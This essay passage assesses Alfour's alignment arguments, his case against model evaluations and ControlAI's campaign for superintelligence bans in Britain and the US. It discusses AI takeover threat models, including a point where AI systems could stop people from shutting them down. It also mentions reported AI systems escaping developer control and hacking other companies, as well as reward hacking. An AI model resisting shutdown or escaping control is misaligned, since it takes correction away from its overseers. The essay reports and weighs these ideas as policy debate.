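Alfour gave his own version of the alignment argument in July 2025, in the Clearer Thinking interview with Spencer Greenberg. It depends on a strict definition, under which a system is aligned only if people who simply followed what it said would realise human values. Someone would have to establish what those values are, reconcile the ones that conflict, and find ways of planning that still work when predictions turn out wrong. Good intentions are not enough, because alignment also requires understanding. Alfour said a child isn't aligned even with itself, since it doesn't understand enough to act in its own interest.

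Greenberg thought most people would attribute such failures to a lack of intelligence. Alfour replied that saying a model would be aligned if it were smarter and knew how to be aligned assumes the problem away. His definition makes it easy to show that alignment is unsolved. But no person or government meets that standard either, so a model's failure to meet it doesn't by itself show that the model is dangerous.

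The argument about tests is stronger. When people notice a fault in a model, they write a test for it, and developers train the model until it passes. Eventually the model passes every test anyone has thought of, and nobody can tell whether it is aligned. Alfour imagined a test about choosing between ten atheists and ten Christians. An atheist and a Christian would mark different answers as correct, and a company could train a model to satisfy either. That conflict is obvious, but Alfour said that if he and Greenberg listed a thousand contradictions in human values, they should conclude that they had missed a million more. Good behaviour over an hour is also weak evidence of good behaviour over years.

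If someone expects that enough tests will catch all the problems, Alfour would ask them to set AI aside and write the principles down as a constitution. He would then ask whether they would trust a government, possibly a world government, to follow that text with no chance to revise it. Alfour thinks that obviously nobody should, because people are too bad at foreseeing how large systems behave. Countries survive badly written laws because they can change them later.

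Greenberg objected that AI isn't like this, because companies repeatedly build, test and improve their models. Alfour agreed that this would be a good way to proceed, but said the companies instead want to build AGI, automate research and reach superintelligence as fast as possible, which would end the process of trial and correction. AI research also becomes harder for governments to control as it needs fewer people.

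This answer concerns where the companies are heading and doesn't dispute Greenberg's description of the present. The comparison with the constitution holds only once people can no longer correct the system. Alfour's own model of good regulation illustrates this. He would accept an international agreement to develop AI in small steps, with agents kept to short tasks until they had proved safe in many settings, and he likened it to the work of the Food and Drug Administration. Drug regulators can't list every possible side effect either, but they manage because trials grow in stages and they can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. The argument therefore depends on whether people would have time to try again after a failure.

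A reader of The Compendium had suggested aligning AI to a constitution with rules for settling conflicts and for amending itself. That would deal with the rigidity, provided the AI let people amend it. In the interview, Alfour objected that nobody can even say what a model should do when its written principles contradict each other. A principle like "do no harm" gives little guidance when almost every choice harms someone.

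Greenberg also hoped that people would learn from their mistakes as AI agents began to handle bank accounts and email. Alfour was "very skeptical". He said that people stop using AI where it visibly fails but won't connect slower damage with it, and that AI companies spend heavily on blaming app developers and users. He called gradual release "frog boiling", because if each model is only slightly better than the last, there is never an obvious moment to stop.

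Alfour's broader complaint is that alignment is not yet a science. He argues that researchers have no shared vocabulary or objective measure of progress, and cannot say which of two methods is better. Christiano had told him in 2022 that researchers could measure some things, such as whether they were reducing reward hacking. Both can be right, since researchers can measure progress on one fault without knowing how much of the problem is left.

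### A halt of at least two decades

The two-decade halt that Alfour named to Hastings-Woodhouse in 2025 was a minimum. The main reason for its length is the amount of work his definition of alignment requires. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said reliable knowledge of human values was far off, and that acting on it would take "big leaps" in prediction and decision theory. He gave no timetable for this work. He thought people might be able to build a world government worth trusting "a hundred years from now".

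Karnofsky also considered a very long halt. He wrote in 2023 that even decades might not be enough to prepare, and that the right course could be decades of pauses with small advances in between. His condition for resuming was clearer than Alfour's. Developers would go ahead once they could show how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then stop again. Alfour said it will be "pretty obvious" when alignment becomes a science, because institutions will be better and people will be living better lives, a test that a government would struggle to write into a treaty.

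A long halt is also harder to enforce. Karnofsky feared that if a ban covered large training runs but not chips and algorithms, progress would be extraordinarily fast when it ended. A longer ban would allow more chips and algorithmic advances to accumulate. Yet a commenter on *We're Not Ready* estimated that also stopping hardware for more than ten years would probably dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, and doubted that the public would accept the job losses.

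### Points of no return

Alfour's essay "AI Timelines and Points of no return" argues that if preparation takes decades, the world has to stop while it still can. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar point in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could be years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. A critic doubted that there would be any such identifiable moment, since influence may decline gradually. When a reader brought up Kokotajlo's essay, Alfour called it "clearly relevant".

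Alfour distinguishes two points of no return. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful enough to prevent people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or even their love lives depend on them. He thinks the soft point is about as irreversible as the hard one and will quite likely come first.

One reader thought the point of no return had clearly come already. Another recalled that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying users because people liked it. That shows how users' attachment can get a model restored, though OpenAI was reversing a product decision, and a government with safety reasons might have held firm. The second reader put the point of no return later, when even those in power can't discover that a system is misaligned or can't act on the discovery.

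The most important objection was that political will comes and goes. A government might want to stop AI tomorrow even if none does today, so it was unclear in what sense anything had become irreversible. Alfour replied that he should have explained this better. He meant a time when "everything is so captive" that no independent will to govern is left, not just one when nobody happens to want regulation. He thought some chances had already gone. He could no longer imagine a single G20 country making a ban on superintelligence its priority, or a Western country leading a fight against the big technology companies, though he thought both had once been conceivable.

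The reader could easily imagine it. China's leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten war to force negotiations. Mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, though perhaps too late if AI advances quickly. The reader admitted that neither scenario was pleasant or sure to work, but both count against the claim that those chances are gone. Alfour's clarification saves the concept by making irreversibility part of its definition, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish a government that has permanently lost the will to act from one that could find it after an election or a disaster.

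## The campaign for a ban and the dispute with AI safety organisations, 2025–2026

Alfour does his political work as an adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit founded in October 2023 by Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote The Compendium. Leahy directs its work in the United States. Alfour also publishes essays on the blog cognition.cafe and on LessWrong. In several of them he attacks organisations that an outsider would take for ControlAI's allies.

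### The Direct Institutional Plan

At first ControlAI ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes and the EU's AI Act. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence, mostly through the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Under the plan, ControlAI's staff tell lawmakers directly about the risk and ask them to back a ban. Alfour says he originated the plan.

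Alfour thinks most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence, or that it might kill everyone. In his view, policy organisations act as if lawmakers knew the argument but had not accepted it, so they worry about looking respectable and staying inside the Overton window. He thinks they should simply tell people about the risk.

Alfour divides the work into attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets attention with adverts for the public and cold emails to politicians, then informs politicians by briefing them in person. The evidence he shares most often is a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies. ControlAI mostly skips persuasion because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Action takes more effort because one representative can do little alone and ControlAI has to find something suitable for each one to do.

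Campaigners in Britain usually ask for a signature on a statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It doesn't call for a ban, so a signature is weaker evidence of support for one than it first appears.

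Friedman reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (2025) that ControlAI's campaign passed 100 supporters among British lawmakers in December 2025. Alfour counted 112 in February 2026, after ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel gave the number as over 125 in July, and Miotti has said it is more than 130. Alfour expected support to grow faster as more lawmakers signed, but signatures have come in more slowly since the first 100, which took a little over a year to collect. This may be because the lawmakers who were easiest to reach signed early, or because ControlAI turned to harder requests.

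*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Alex Amadori and Alfour, counts 21 public declarations by British lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed. It also reports that a single employee in Canada, with no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Alfour and Leahy testified to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress in five months. According to its website, it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024.

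ControlAI also takes credit for prompting two debates in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax asked the government to protect humanity from risks "including extinction", and feared there might be only five years to do it. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). He cited the Warnock committee as a model because it proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments long before scientists could reach that limit. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, the government's spokesman, replied that there was "considerable debate", and that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030.

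### What $50 million might buy

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that if ControlAI's budget rose to $50 million a year, it would have roughly a 10% chance of achieving an international ban within the next few years, and with $500 million roughly 30%. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months, and for around two billion advert views in the United States. They estimate that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so ControlAI might concentrate on a tenth of American adults and reach each about 30 times.

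They admit the probabilities are mostly gut feeling. They considered six barriers, including keeping a good internal culture during very fast growth, making the issue one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries, and getting a ban that either includes China or can deter it. If the six were independent and equally hard, ControlAI would need about a 68% chance of getting past each to reach 10% overall, which seems high for getting such a ban.

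The budget is small for such an ambitious campaign because they expect little organised opposition. They reason that almost nobody wants to die, whatever their party or income. But the dispute is mostly about whether superintelligence would kill people, and a ban would cost some companies a lot of money. Miotti noted in a comment that an industry-backed fund had raised more than $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulating AI, but said the estimate already allowed for heavier lobbying.

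### The spectre

Alfour's February 2026 essay "The Spectre haunting the 'AI Safety' Community" tries to explain why others had not done all this years earlier. The spectre is his name for the community's habit of offering anyone who worries about extinction something to do that does not involve telling the public. He describes it as a habit of the whole community, with no one person or group behind it. An investor can put money into Anthropic. A programmer can join an AI company's safety team or an organisation that tests models, a policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and a philanthropist can fund any of these.

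Alfour thinks the habit lasts because each choice is defensible. It feels like professionalism, and it spares people an argument with friends who work at AI companies. He says ControlAI went through this too when it ran its early campaigns to get funding. Donors have often asked him why they shouldn't support a less awkward project, and he answers that those projects don't work.

The charge resembles the one he and Leahy made in 2023, but this time he could point to results. One reader was unimpressed by them. By the reader's count, only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and the rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The reader looked up five of the MPs and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres.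 Two debates in the House of Lords did not seem like much to the reader either, because the Lords debates several subjects every working day.

Alfour replied that he had not written an impact report. He said experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not tolerate talk of extinction and binding regulation, and ControlAI had shown they were wrong. The reader was willing to accept that. But the essay also treats people who test models or support government safety institutes as having avoided the honest course, and the reader thought Alfour needed evidence that his approach worked better than theirs. Alfour then made an ethical argument that someone who believes in extinction risk and works on AI policy is being dishonest if they don't make that belief clear, whatever the effect on their influence.

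The reader made the stronger case in this exchange. A hundred signatures show that lawmakers will listen, which counts against the experts' warning. They don't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere or what anyone's motives were. Alfour's ethical point doesn't depend on the signatures, but it applies only to people who privately share his fears, not to someone who thinks the risk is 2% and testing is useful.

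Others were more impressed, including the director of a French group that does similar work. Another critic accused ControlAI of dishonesty in turn, saying that its deepfakes campaign used cherry-picked statistics and was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour asked for specifics and said the detailed arguments were in a separate report. The 2026 strategy post calls the campaign "a sincere effort" and says ControlAI later decided to focus on extinction risk.

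Another reader objected to skipping persuasion, arguing that information may be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but that the politician would have to accept the whole argument to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wanted a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last, and asked how the reader would tell a "real" action from a "fake" one.

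### The case against testing models

Alfour thinks evaluations, or "evals", do harm. These are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute often run them before a company releases a model.

Part of his argument comes from the essay "We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad". An overhang here is the gap between what people currently get out of a model and what they could get with better prompts, further training or better software around it. In the comments, Alfour gave coding agents as an example. A model inside a program such as Claude Code, which lets it open files, run tests and try again, does much better on coding tasks than the same model with only further training. Testers who lack the best techniques will therefore underestimate a model. To measure its abilities correctly, they would have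 to be better at drawing them out than AI engineers are now or will be in the next several years.

Alfour thinks that if testers do succeed, they help the developers by showing publicly how to get more from the model, so testers either reassure people falsely or advance the technology.

That leaves out some possibilities. Testers can keep their methods private, and they can report that a model has *at least* a certain ability without implying that it has no others. A reader also asked Alfour to name something useful that existing models could do but nobody was getting them to do. He named areas for improvement, such as prompting and fine-tuning, but no task, and answered that people now know far more about using models than they did three years ago and will know more in another three, so a failure to think of examples proves little. This is a reasonable argument that some overhang exists,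 but it doesn't establish how large the overhang is, and a small one would do little damage to a test with a generous safety margin.

In "Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad", Alfour challenged Apollo's published theory of how evaluations would reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action on worrying results. He said no such regulation existed and that, as far as he knew, no outside test had ever forced a company to delay or withhold a model. He also thinks evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In his view, if leading experts warn that a research programme might kill everyone, the companies should have to prove that it won't, but they can now continue unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

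His last complaint was that the testers lacked independence. Companies decide whether testers get access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and Alfour said insiders had told him they would lose access if they criticised a company publicly. Staff also move between the testers and the companies. METR's chief executive, for example, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. The chief executive had also said in an interview that nothing METR had done so far amounted to meaningful oversight.

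One reader replied that regulations did exist, citing the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas, and said evaluators had often helped to get such rules passed. The reader also said that, at least in common-law systems, anyone who wants a new restriction has to make the case for it. American drug regulators gained the power to require companies to prove that medicines were safe and effective only in 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules. This example is awkward for Alfour, who had named the Food and Drug Administration as a model the year before. Another reader thought evaluators made regulation easier to pass, because lawmakers could make an existing voluntary system compulsory instead of inventing one.

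### Safety researchers and bargaining power

Alfour also thinks that people who join AI companies to make them safer weaken one another's bargaining position. In "It will cost you nothing to 'bribe' a Utilitarian", he argues that a company that needs people who worry about safety may have to offer them something extra, such as higher pay or a promise to be more careful. He calls this extra the "safety premium" and says it falls as more such people apply.

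Suppose a company wants to hire ten safety researchers and gets ten applicants, each of whom will join only if it reserves a certain share of its computing power for safety. The least demanding wants 1%, the next 2%, and so on up to 10%, so the company has to reserve 10% to fill every post. If a careers charity finds ten more applicants with the same range of demands, the company can hire the ten least demanding of the twenty by reserving 5%. With a hundred applicants spread evenly across that range, it needs to reserve only 1%.

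A utilitarian judges an action by its total consequences. The title presumably refers to someone who would take the job for almost nothing extra because it seems to do some good. In a comment, Alfour named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that is proud that some of the people it advised now work at DeepMind and Anthropic.

An objection in the comments was that only a few companies are racing to build AGI, while supply and demand are easiest to picture with many employers. Alfour replied that people can reason about bargaining power even with one company and one employee, and that more applicants reduce the premium however many companies there are. He's right, and having few employers would normally weaken the applicants' position. A bigger problem is that he counts only what researchers can demand before they join. Ten people who reduce the premium might still do useful research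 once inside, or speak up later. In September 2026 several employees of AI companies spoke up by endorsing an American bill to ban superintelligence.

### Anthropic's "option" to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", about AI systems that might soon design their successors with little human help. The company thought the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems, Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Some newspapers took this as a call for a pause.

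ControlAI answered a week later in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which also appears among Alfour's posts on LessWrong. It accused Anthropic and OpenAI of choosing vague words to signal caution to worried people and progress to investors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had told CNN, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI advised readers to ignore vague statements about pausing and look at what the companies had committed to, which was automating AI research.

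ControlAI read Anthropic's post correctly, because wanting the option to pause is different from wanting a pause. It was less fair to Clark. A commenter on *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* quoted more of the interview, in which Clark asked how people could "maintain control over fleets of scientists" far bigger and faster than any they had dealt with before. ControlAI had said he avoided the subject. Clark had also promised in Anthropic's post to organise discussions on coordination and publish the results. Readers had caught The Compendium quoting Anthropic selectively in 2024, and the habit is damaging for people whose main complaint is that others mislead by omission.

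Another reader of the same post thought the companies might simply disagree with ControlAI. Someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions would want to be able to pause later, but would see a pause now as an enormous waste.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

By September 2026 ControlAI had a bill for British lawmakers to support, which was more demanding than a statement. It had drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that it would restrict the precursors of such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

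Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The letter is much better evidence for Alfour's approach than the earlier signatures, because its signatories asked for the ban itself. It also supports the expectation that persuasion would matter once the requests got harder. The government declined, and bills of this kind very rarely become law without its help. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government was nevertheless considering narrower measures on national security. By 30 November Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*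 (2026).

The American bill is better known. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. One of the employees who endorsed it worked on safety at OpenAI.

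A few years ago, many safety advocates thought that proposing a ban on superintelligence would make them look ridiculous. Now a well-known senator is proposing one, so the Overton window has moved, at least on the left of American politics. It's much less clear that ControlAI moved it. The announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention the group. Sanders pointed instead to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control and broken into other companies' computers. Those incidents might have led to a bill even if nobody had briefed Congress.

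The bills' definitions of superintelligence may cause trouble. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI, and perhaps some models already on sale. The British definition is narrower and depends on whether a system could defeat human control. Under either bill, someone would have to test what a model can do before deciding whether it is legal, so a ban would need the kind of testers Alfour wants people to stop funding.
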